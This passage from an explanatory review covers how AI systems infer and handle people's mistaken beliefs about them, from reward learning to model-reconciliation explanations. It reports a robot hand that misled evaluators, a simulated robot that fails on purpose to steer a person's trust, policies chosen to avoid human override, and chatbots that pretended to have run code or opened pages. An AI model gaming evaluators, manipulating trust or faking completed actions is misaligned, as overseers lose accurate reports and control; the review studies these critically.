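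Lang and Forré proved results about belief models but ran no experiments. Lang and colleagues ran tests in which they wrote the evaluator's beliefs themselves, over a handful of outcomes. These tests show that knowing an evaluator's beliefs can help in tiny problems, but neither paper tests whether a foundation model can reproduce a real person's misreadings.

### Whether beliefs are easier to learn than values

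One objection is that an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs may be as hard to get as the values it is supposed to reveal. The designer would need to know what the evaluator would think had happened in every clip, which depends on her knowledge, her attention and her opinion of the AI. Her choices alone are often not enough to distinguish what she wants from what she believes.

Lang and Forré reply that the designer needs only a model that covers the exact one. This answers part of the objection well, because the designer no longer has to know which concepts the person uses and can include many more features than the person does. But the covering model must still reproduce the person's score for every observation, so it offers little help to a designer who is wrong about what the person noticed.

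Beliefs about what happened are easier to check than values, which is a better reason for optimism. A researcher can show someone a video, ask whether a simulated hand grasped an object, and compare the answer with the simulator's record. There is no comparable record of what a person really values. People with similar training probably make similar mistakes, so some evaluators' answers could also help predict what others believe.

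That check requires someone to know what happened. This is easy in a simulation, but an evaluator may misread a large program because nobody fully understands it. The algorithm would then have to rely on the AI's own beliefs about what happened for λ. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which the AI sees only part of the state. Errors in its model of the environment lead to errors in its beliefs, and then to errors in the reward it infers.

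Some researchers have tried to improve feedback without a full model of the evaluator's beliefs. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the usual formula for people's choices to account for annotators' knowledge and judgment. Only treating some labels as less reliable would not have been enough for the robot hand, because the mistake always favored the hand. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what it did, though developers would need a way to get accurate answers.

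In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected that hand-written belief states do not carry over to open-ended tasks, and instead trained a monitor to look for deception in the full record of an agent's work. Their objection applies more to the 2024 method than to using foundation models, which could remove the need to write the states by hand.

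Giving evaluators more information, as OpenAI did with the white lines, is simpler when it works, but it may work less well as AI systems improve. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to help people check the output of more capable models. The evaluators knew things that the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results, and people will have less of this advantage over stronger models.

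## Inferring a person's belief about the AI from what they do

Most of the methods described so far correct for a person's mistaken beliefs only if those beliefs are known, and in most of the tests the researchers supplied them. An AI working with real people would have to learn them, mainly from what people do, but those actions also depend on what people want.

### Mistakes that make sense to the person

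Someone who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft may be pressing buttons at random, or she may be flying well for a game with weaker gravity. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start from the second possibility. They look for her *internal dynamics*, the transition probabilities *T* that she has in mind. In their model, the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where

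*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

The average is over the next states *s*′ that she expects, which may differ from those that actually follow, and *V*(*s*′) is the value she sees in continuing from *s*′. The researchers set the task, so the reward *R* is known. The algorithm adjusts *T* to make her recorded actions as probable as possible.

One task is not enough to infer *T*, the person's belief about what each action does. If she always tries to reach the same landing site, the algorithm can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads there. Several tasks with different goals rule that out, because a single *T* has to fit her actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting *T* to outcomes that some real action could produce.

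Once the algorithm has *T*, it can help without knowing her goal. When she presses a button, it works out where she expects the craft to go next and takes the action that will actually bring the craft closest to there. Twelve people playing the game Lunar Lander landed more often and crashed less often with this help than without it. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

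The fitted dynamics described a slower game than the real one. That could mean people underestimated gravity, but it could also mean they understood the game and couldn't react fast enough. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but can't plan with them. The cause matters little if the AI only adjusts the controls, but it matters a lot if the AI is deciding whether to explain how the craft works, since an explanation won't speed up anyone's reactions.

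### Learning values and beliefs together

Outside an experiment, an AI seldom knows the person's reward. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) try to infer the person's reward and beliefs together from her ratings of a robot's behavior. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. Its owner doesn't know this, so she gives it low ratings for skipping the living room. An algorithm that assumed she knew about the problem would take the low ratings as a reason to send the vacuum into the living room.

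The model assumes that a person works out what the robot should do, given her reward and her belief about how it moves, and then rates the robot by how closely its actions match. The rating is the highest possible score multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities she would give to each of the robot's actions. If she would give its two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the robot gets 60% of the highest possible score. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over rewards and another over beliefs, and adjusts both until they account for her ratings.

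Gong and Zhang tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a simulated person who thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. The reward their method learned had an error of 12.2. A version that assumed she was right about the robot had an error of 26.7 and learned roughly the reverse of what she wanted.

Ratings of a robot's actions can give little evidence of whether a person misunderstands the actions or has a different goal. In a single column of squares, someone who wants the robot at the bottom but thinks "up" moves it down will prefer "up" in every square except the lowest. Someone who wants it at the top and understands the actions will prefer "up" in every square except the highest, so only ratings from the two end squares can tell them apart.

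They also ran a study in which people rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. Some saw a humanoid and others saw a wheeled robot perform the same seven demonstrations. Before watching, people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The joint method inferred both differences in the right direction, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

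The experiment had only 12 usable participants per robot, so it is weak evidence about how accurate the method is. The model also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same while they watch, but a few demonstrations might have shown them that the humanoid had a steady hand. Joint learning can also do much worse than learning from known rewards when those are available. When Reddy and colleagues adapted an earlier joint method to a simulated grid, it beat guessing but did much worse than fitting the dynamics first.

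### People who forget

A person's belief can also drift because she forgets what she has seen. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who plans well with a faulty memory. The simulated user sees an object at one end of a T-shaped maze and then must walk to the matching object at the other end. At each step, she forgets each thing she saw with probability θ. When θ is 0.4, she lingers to get several looks at the object. At 0.7, she sometimes forgets and goes back to check, and at 1 she picks a side at random without looking.

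The AI sees only her movements and what she could observe. It keeps many guesses about θ and, for each one, many guesses about what she remembers. After every step, it gives more weight to the guesses under which her move was likely. Suppose it starts with even odds that she has perfect memory (θ = 0) or is forgetful (θ = 0.7), and she turns back to check. If a forgetful user would do that 30% of the time and one with perfect memory 1% of the time, the probability that she is forgetful rises to 97%.

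After 100 steps, the average error in the estimates of θ was below 0.01. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left users alone if they had good memories, gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and advice, and told users with almost no memory which way to go.

These users were simulated with the same model that the AI used to interpret them, and the AI had an accurate description of how the maze and the forgetting worked. The tests therefore show that the computation is feasible, but not that real people forget in this way. The false beliefs were also about the maze, not the assistant. Zhu and colleagues' approach might extend to a user who forgets that her assistant failed at a task last month, but someone would first have to model how people remember such failures.

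### One action with two explanations

Even a perfect record of a person's choices may not reveal what they believe. Suppose Clara and Dev each stop an AI from doing a task that would gain them 10 if it went well. Clara thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and she would lose 20 if it failed. By the earlier threshold rule, she should let it proceed only if it is right at least 67% of the time. Dev thinks it is right 90% of the time, but he would lose 100 if it failed, so his threshold is about 91%.

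If the AI is really right 90% of the time, Clara has underestimated it and would probably like to know. Dev has judged it correctly and has good reason to stop it. An AI that assumed his caution came from ignorance might try to talk him out of a sensible decision.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that a person's behavior doesn't determine her reward. They divide a person into a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how she pursues her goals, including false beliefs. By watching her, an AI can at best learn her policy π exactly. But every possible reward *R* is consistent with π, because there is always some planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = π. Once the AI knows π, watching her for longer can't help, because π already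 specifies everything she would do.

The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, but some of the simplest are absurd. If Clara always stops the AI, all of these fit:

- she has no preferences, and stops the AI regardless;
- she values stopping it for its own sake, and always does what is most rewarding at that moment;
- she hates stopping it, and always does what is least rewarding at that moment.

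Each explanation is barely longer than a plain description of what she does, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A realistic account would also have to specify what she wants and how her judgment goes wrong. Turning that account into its opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and pursues it as badly as possible, is easy and adds little length.

The proofs measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, so they depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer. They conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone.

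Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies when the AI doesn't know how the person plans. If it can assume that Clara does what is best given her beliefs, it can rule out that she is working against her own goals. They accept that more than one combination of reward and belief may still fit her choices. Clara and Dev, for example, both choose rationally and still make the same choices. But this ambiguity is much easier to resolve, because the two would behave differently in other situations.

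### Evidence that separates beliefs from values

The easiest way to tell Clara from Dev is to ask how often they think the AI will get the task right. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how well people's answers to this kind of question explain their feedback. Their 211 participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. The researchers randomly told them that the ground was stable or slippery, and asked how likely the elf was to slip on a path near the edge. Participants then chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made her replan. They never saw her walk, so they couldn't learn from the results.

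People who thought the ground was slippery favored safer routes with all three kinds of feedback, although everyone had the same goal. The slip rating accounted for an estimated 56% of the instructions' effect when the map showed grass and about a third when it showed ice. One rating on a five-point scale may miss part of what people believe, and some participants may have followed the instructions without believing them. These shares are also less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the ratings.

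People's answers may also differ from the beliefs they act on. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students rated an assistant's reliability poorly just after most of them had followed its advice. Answering is also a kind of behavior, so an AI that takes an answer as honest is making one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

Another option is to vary the stakes. Suppose someone offers to refund part of the loss if the AI fails. A person who believes the AI is right with probability *q* will let it proceed if the gain is at least

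(1 − *q*)/*q* × (loss − refund).

| | Clara (*q* = 0.6, loss 20) | Dev (*q* = 0.9, loss 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable gain, no refund | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Smallest acceptable gain, refund of 5 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Fall for each 1 refunded | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The bottom row shows their beliefs, because it equals (1 − *q*)/*q* and does not depend on the loss. Clara thinks failure is fairly likely, so a refund is worth much more to her than to Dev. The top row alone would not be enough, since Clara would have the same figure as Dev if a failure cost her 16.7 instead of 20.

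This calculation assumes that people give gains and losses equal weight. If Dev weighted losses twice as heavily as gains, his smallest acceptable gain would fall by 0.22 for each 1 refunded, and the AI would conclude that he thought it was right only 82% of the time. Most users would also not sit through a series of such offers, though an AI might learn something similar from tasks whose stakes naturally differ.

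The AI can also use tasks whose value to the person is already known, as Reddy and colleagues did. If an experimenter pays 10 for a success and charges 20 for a failure, Clara will stop the AI and Dev will let it proceed. The AI can then use what it learns about their beliefs to interpret their choices on tasks they care about. This works only if they think the AI is equally reliable at both kinds of task. Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests that people's beliefs do not carry over unchanged from one question to another.

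### Literal and teaching humans

An AI that infers beliefs in any of these ways depends on a model of the person, and some wrong models do more harm than others. As mentioned earlier, Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. Write *U*(*human*, *AI*) for their shared payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. An AI marked L expects a literal human, and one marked P expects a teacher. The full theorem is

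*U*(P, P) ≥ *U*(P, L) ≥ *U*(L, L) ≥ *U*(L, P).

Its proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The AI that expects a teacher is, by definition, the best possible partner for one, so replacing it with a literal AI cannot help.
2. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal AI as a literal human would.
3. The literal AI is the best possible partner for a literal human, so replacing it with one that expects a teacher cannot help.

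Step 2 fails if a person tries to teach but misunderstands how the AI learns. She might repeat a move for emphasis when the AI interprets each repetition as a sign that she is lost, and do worse than if she had simply done the task. The theorem also doesn't prove that a literal AI is always better, because that depends on how many people teach. In the earlier block-building example, the AI that expected teaching did better if more than half of people taught it.

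The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people crossed a grid with three colors of tile, where each color was either safe or penalized. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix, the accuracy of the AI that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal AI's accuracy hardly changed. The AI that expected teaching was still more accurate than the literal AI in the simulation, so the mix cannot fully explain why the literal AI did slightly better with real teachers. People must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

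A model that mixed literal and teaching behavior predicted people's moves far better than a model of either alone, but the AI that used it was no better at working out which tiles were safe. Milli and Dragan also construct a small example in which the model that better predicts behavior is worse at inferring what people want. This happens only because the AI assumes that two goals are equally common when one appears twice as often in the data. With the right starting probabilities, the better predictor would also have been better at inference. Their human data are stronger evidence than this example that improving predictions may not be enough to improve inference.

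Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic approach by showing how little a literal AI can learn from one action. Suppose that under the person's true goal she has *k* equally good actions, and that a rival goal allows all of those and others, *m* in total. If the AI starts with probability *b* on the true goal, then after seeing her take one of those *k* actions its probability cannot exceed

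*mb* / (*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)),

however rational it thinks she is. With *k* = 1, *m* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 18%. An AI that expects teaching can become certain at once, as R3 did in the block-building example.

This limit applies to each action separately. If she faced the same choice repeatedly, the literal AI's odds on her true goal would double each time, and it would favor that goal after four choices. There is therefore most reason to expect teaching when the person has only one chance to show her goal, as with the last blocks in the example.

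Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that an AI like R3 gives people more control, but this depends on people using the right signals. They tested their method only in simulation, so they have not shown that people would find those signals.

### How far a small error can spread

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that misreading a person's irrationality can harm reward inference more than the irrationality itself. When the AI had the correct model of a person's irrationality, it inferred rewards reasonably well, and some biases helped. Assuming that everyone was noisily rational did much more harm than switching from one known bias to another. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther off. An AI that assumes she can see both concludes that the large one is worth little more to her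 than the small one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny bias in behavior, if chosen adversarially, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

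Under the threshold rule, an error about a person's belief can have a limited or an unlimited effect on what the AI infers. Suppose a person lets an AI proceed only if the gain is at least 10, and the AI uses this to infer how much she would lose from a failure. The loss is 10*q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is her belief about the AI's reliability. If the AI assumes that *q* is 0.60 when it is 0.65, it infers a loss of 15 instead of 18.6. If it assumes 0.95 when *q* is 0.99, it infers 190 instead of 990. As long as the assumed and true values are both below 0.9, each percentage point of error changes the inferred loss by less than 10, but the possible error has no limit as *q* approaches 1. The AI is therefore most likely to misjudge the loss badly for the people who trust it most.

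## Planning around a wrong belief or correcting it

Suppose an AI has worked out that its user is wrong about what it can do. It can leave her belief alone and choose the plan that turns out best given the mistakes she will make. It can also try to correct her belief by showing her what it can do or by telling her. Planning around the mistake needs no cooperation from her, but she stays mistaken, and the AI has to give up its best plan whenever she would block it.

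### Choosing a plan she will not override

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models an AI that plans around a person's mistakes. A *multi-view decision process* is a Markov decision process with two players and two sets of transition probabilities. Both players receive the same reward, but the AI plans with the true probabilities, μ₁, and the person plans with her own, μ₂. The AI commits to a policy before play begins, and the person sees it and then does whatever is best according to μ₂. A game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game.

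Suppose a self-driving car can use any of three lanes, and its passenger thinks fast lanes are much more dangerous than they are. She can take the wheel at any time, but doing so takes 1 unit of effort.

| Lane | True value | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 |

If the car picks the fast lane, she expects 2 from leaving it there and 5 − 1 = 4 from moving to the slow lane herself, so she takes over and they end up with 4. If the car picks the middle lane, she expects 4.5 from leaving it there, so she doesn't intervene and they get 8.

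Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that three values always come in the same order:

1. the best result if the AI could choose both players' policies (10 in this example);
2. the best result the AI can get given how she will respond (8);
3. the result if the AI plans as though she shared its model (4).

The first value is at least as high as the second because the AI cannot do better than if it chose for both players. The second is at least as high as the third because an AI that knows her model can still choose the naive plan if that plan is best.

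The AI can sometimes gain by randomizing. Suppose the human must decide whether to take over before she sees which lane the car picks. If the car commits to the fast lane just under 20% of the time and the middle lane otherwise, she expects an average of slightly more than 4 and does not take over. The true average is almost 8.4.

The person in this model knows exactly what the AI will do and misjudges only the effects. The model therefore doesn't cover a passenger who is surprised when the car changes lanes. The researchers defend the assumption that the person knows what the AI will do by describing her behavior as the endpoint of a process of adapting to it. The AI also has to know μ₂, which it would have to learn by methods like those in the last section.

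### The cost of ignoring her mistake

An AI that ignores her mistake loses at most

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best joint policy, if each reward is between 0 and 1. Here ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible next state, and takes the largest total for any state and pair of actions.

This limit is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, which the researchers used in their simulations, it equals 760 times the difference between the models, while the highest possible total reward is only 20. The limit is therefore uninformative once the difference exceeds about 0.026, and a person who puts the chance of an accident at 3% when it is 1% already differs from the truth by 0.04. A tighter version depends on how far her response departs from the ideal one and how much her actions affect what happens. If she can barely influence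 the car, her mistake does little harm, however large it is.

Finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof shows that any two-player game, even one between players who want different things, can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process. Disagreement about the facts can therefore be as hard to plan for as a conflict of interest. What the human does now depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the best policy may depend on how the players reached the current state. The paper's algorithm finds an approximate answer by working backwards from the final step. In each state, it considers every action the human might take, finds the AI's best way of making that action look right to her, and keeps the best result.

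Two simulations tested this by letting a person override the AI for a small or large penalty. In one, set on a highway, she overestimated the risk of accidents, by a factor of 25 in some tests. In the other, she and the AI looked for food on a 5-by-5 grid while keeping a shelter from collapsing, and she thought diagonal moves were more likely to go wrong than they were. In both, an AI that knew her model did considerably better than a naive one that assumed she shared its own. When the penalty was small, the naive AI did worse than letting her mistaken model decide everything. The lane example shows why. If the passenger simply drove, she and the car would get 5, but with a naive car they get 4, because she ends up in the slow lane anyway and has to take over to get there.

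Results also improved as the penalty for overriding increased. If taking the wheel carried a penalty of 4 instead of 1, the passenger would expect a net reward of only 1 from doing it, and the car could use the fast lane without being overridden. This is a poor reason to make real overrides difficult. A higher penalty helps in the simulations because they assume the AI's model is correct, but overrides exist mainly for cases where the AI is wrong.

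### Failing early to reveal a limit

The passenger never learns, but in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), the person can learn from what the robot does. The two play the same game for several rounds. A table gives their shared reward for each pair of actions, with a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. The robot knows the true table, but the person starts with a wrong one. In each round, the robot picks a row, and the person chooses the action that looks best to her in that row. With probability α, she then learns the true rewards in that row only.

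The researchers consider three versions of this learning:

- She learns before she acts, and the robot can tell from the reward whether she did.
- She learns after she acts, and the robot finds out before the next round, for instance by asking her.
- She learns after she acts, and the robot has to infer it from her later choices.

In the last version, each row can be untried, possibly learned or definitely learned, so a robot with ten actions has to plan over 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. In the other two, planning time grows only in proportion to the number of robot actions times the number of rounds. These are easier because the robot should do all its teaching at the start. Once the human has learned a row, the robot should keep playing the best row she knows. Any better row worth teaching later would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it.

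In the experiment, a person and a robot cleared cups and bottles from a table. The robot could not see one of the bins and might knock another bin off the table. It also could not lift the farther bottle while it was full of water. The reward was the number of objects in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
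| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A person who doesn't know the robot's limits just clears the cups. Suppose α is 0.9, as the researchers assumed, and the robot can only infer what she has learned. If it tries to lift both bottles in every round, its expected reward is 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Doing nothing would earn 6. With only two rounds, it would expect 3.6 from trying and 4 from doing nothing, so the gain in the second round would not make up for the loss in the first.

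Sixty people played three rounds each. The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed a person would learn the whole table from any row. The second robot began with the nearer bottle, to avoid a reward of 0, and then tried both. But in the group where it had to infer what people had learned, six out of ten people had not worked out that the robot couldn't lift the full bottle, so it failed anyway. On average, the robot that failed first earned 42% more when it had to infer what people had learned and 52% more when it could find out directly.

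People in the experiment learned from an explanation as well as from watching. When the robot failed to lift the bottle, the experimenter told them that its motors had exceeded their limits and briefly explained how force and distance affect them. Even with that help, 73% emptied the bottle in the second round, fewer than the 90% the model assumed, though everyone did so by the third. A failure on its own might teach people much less, as they would have to guess whether the bottle was too heavy, too slippery or out of reach.

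### Raising and lowering trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* also has a robot clear a table. The robot tracks a person's trust as a single number, which tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails. It estimates this number from whether the person steps in. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The reward for a success is 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, and the reward for a failure is 0, −4 and −9 respectively. If the person picks up an object herself, the reward is 0.

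A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because the glass was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first. Among 201 online participants, it reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. In a test with a physical robot and 20 participants, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. The robot never failed in these experiments, so more trust was always better.

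The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time, and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot had to attempt every object, but it could fail on purpose. It tried the can first to see whether the person would step in. If she didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would be likely to stop it when it reached for the glass. Failing with three bottles gives up 0.9, while letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 on average, so the deliberate failures are worthwhile if they make her at least 12 percentage points more likely to intervene. The best policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust.

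Both robots fail on purpose, but only one failure accurately shows what the robot can do. When the robot in Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiment fails to lift a full bottle, it really can't lift it. The simulated robot drops bottles it could have carried, so its human partner ends up with a correct belief about the glass but a false one about the bottles. The researchers explain that their robot arm has no way to speak. A robot that could warn its partner about the glass, or leave the glass for her, would have much less reason to fail on purpose.

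An assistant that uses words can respond to trust more openly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by arguing for the AI's answer when people's trust was low and against it when their trust was high. The method required people to report their trust in the AI, because their behavior alone did not show it well enough.

### Showing what the AI is trying to do

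People can also misjudge an AI's goal. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who must fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is the tool closest to the person, so an AI that expects her to take it makes a long trip to the extinguisher. But if she watches the AI and adjusts, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her, which saves time overall.

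The AI assumes that the human player interprets its moves as if they came from an ordinary person who was paying no attention to her. The researchers used data from a separate group of players to learn how such people move. The AI then uses Bayes' rule to predict which goal she will think it has.

The test used an 8-by-8 grid where both players had two possible goals and scored only if they reached matching ones. Observers who watched an AI that took the shortest route identified its goal only 55% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did much better when the AI had learned to choose moves that would make its goal clear. In the final experiment, with 400 people and five kinds of AI, the AI that took account of people's beliefs did best.

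In the simulations, an AI scored lower when it was wrong about how its partner would treat its moves. With partners who inferred the AI's goal from its moves, the AI that expected this scored 0.77, and one that expected people to ignore it scored 0.66. With partners who did ignore the AI, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.63. The study is about beliefs about the AI's goals, not its abilities. A person may see that a robot is heading for the extinguisher and still be wrong about whether the robot can lift it.

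### The smallest explanation

An AI that can explain itself does not have to wait for her to notice anything. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model. They start with the AI's model, the person's version of it, and a plan π\* that is the cheapest in the AI's model but not in hers. *Model reconciliation* looks for changes that turn her model into a new one, *M̂*, in which

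*C*(π\*, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*),

where *C*(π\*, *M̂*) is the cost of the plan in the new model and *C*\*(*M̂*) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. Each change must bring her model closer to the AI's, so the AI may leave things out but can't make them up. The smallest set of changes that works is a *minimally complete explanation*.

One example is Fetch, a real robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to carry a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements thinks the tucking is a waste of time. Telling her that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves is enough for her to see the plan as the best one.

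But she still doesn't know that the torso matters. If she later finds out that it must be low, the plan will look wrong again, because she thinks the robot needs a separate action to lower it. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest one that stays valid whatever else she learns about the robot. Here, it has two parts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and the torso must be low before the robot moves.

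In tests on standard planning problems, the person's model differed from the AI's in ten ways for block stacking and planetary rovers, and one to three facts were enough for a minimally complete explanation. Delivery problems required four or five facts out of five. Searching for an explanation can also be slow, since ten differences allow 1,024 possible explanations. For four block-stacking problems, the search took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

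Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations with people in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 27 participants judged whether a search-and-rescue robot had chosen the best route, using a map that might be out of date. They could ask for corrections, and most of those who did then judged the route correctly. The study also measured how much worse the robot's routes were when it planned around the old map.

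| Robot's plan | Average number of facts explained | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan on the true map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best plan on the person's map | 0 | 16 |

On these averages, avoiding any explanation nearly tripled the plan's cost, though the exact ratio is unreliable because the rows cover partly different maps. Planning around people's beliefs also didn't fully remove the need for explanations. People asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map.

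The robot knew exactly what was on each participant's map, and participants had no reason to doubt its corrections. A person's beliefs about an AI's abilities are harder to see and may be harder to change. The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the AI can. If she can't, she may have all the right facts and still not see why the AI's plan is best.

### Corrections from language models

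A system might not need a full copy of the person's beliefs if a language model can work out from her question what she has misunderstood. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that starts a conversation when a person interrupts it or does something it did not predict. A language model then works out which facts each of them is missing, so neither the robot's nor the person's understanding has to be correct at the start. The paper describes a planned experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results.

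In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a related system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not have seen this one, may lack the skill, or may need something else to happen first, such as picking up a bottle before pouring from it. The user can disagree. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can tell it that the drawer is closed, and it corrects its record.

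The researchers ran 40 test conversations three times each with Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model. The model was right every time about objects the robot hadn't detected, and 79% of the time about conditions that had to be met first. Some errors came from the robot's database, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "bagganas". The model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Adding a short glossary raised accuracy on conditions from 79% to 92%. Suggestions for fixing a problem, such as moving the wheelchair to get a better view, were right 78% of the time.

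The scored tests did not include a user who thinks the robot has a skill it lacks. The researchers demonstrated that case on the real robot, which explained that it had no training in the skill, but they have not yet tested the system with users. The system also corrects a belief only after the user asks why something isn't possible, and someone who underestimates the robot may never ask.

Ordinary chatbots have often failed to correct users' false beliefs about what they can do, even when a request made the mistake obvious. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, could only read and write text. In 450 conversations, the user asked for something that required an ability the assistant lacked,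 such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier session. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these. Sometimes it responded as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when the requested action was easiest to fake.

Some of these users may have been testing the assistant. Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, but abilities still differ between products that look alike. Making up a result is worse than either planning around the user's belief or correcting it, because the user gets a useless answer and apparent proof that the assistant has the ability. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tools should also show their capabilities outside the conversation, which would help even when the language model's answers were unreliable.

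### What the person is left believing

Planning around a wrong belief can be considerate, as when a driver stays out of the fast lane because a passenger is nervous. It is also sometimes the only option, since there is no time to discuss accident statistics in the middle of a maneuver. But in the lane example, avoiding the fast lane gives up 2 on every trip. If an explanation takes effort worth 6 and has an even chance of convincing the passenger, the expected gain equals the effort after six trips. Without a correction, she also keeps her mistaken belief when she rides in other cars, where nobody is planning around it.

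The stronger reason to explain is that the AI might be wrong. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give the AI the true model, and Chakraborti and colleagues treat the AI's model as the standard for correcting the human's. But a real car might have underestimated the danger of the fast lane. If it tells the human why it wants to use that lane, she can object. If it silently picks a lane she won't override, neither of them finds out that they disagree. The car could still use the middle lane and tell her it chose that lane because she would override the faster one.

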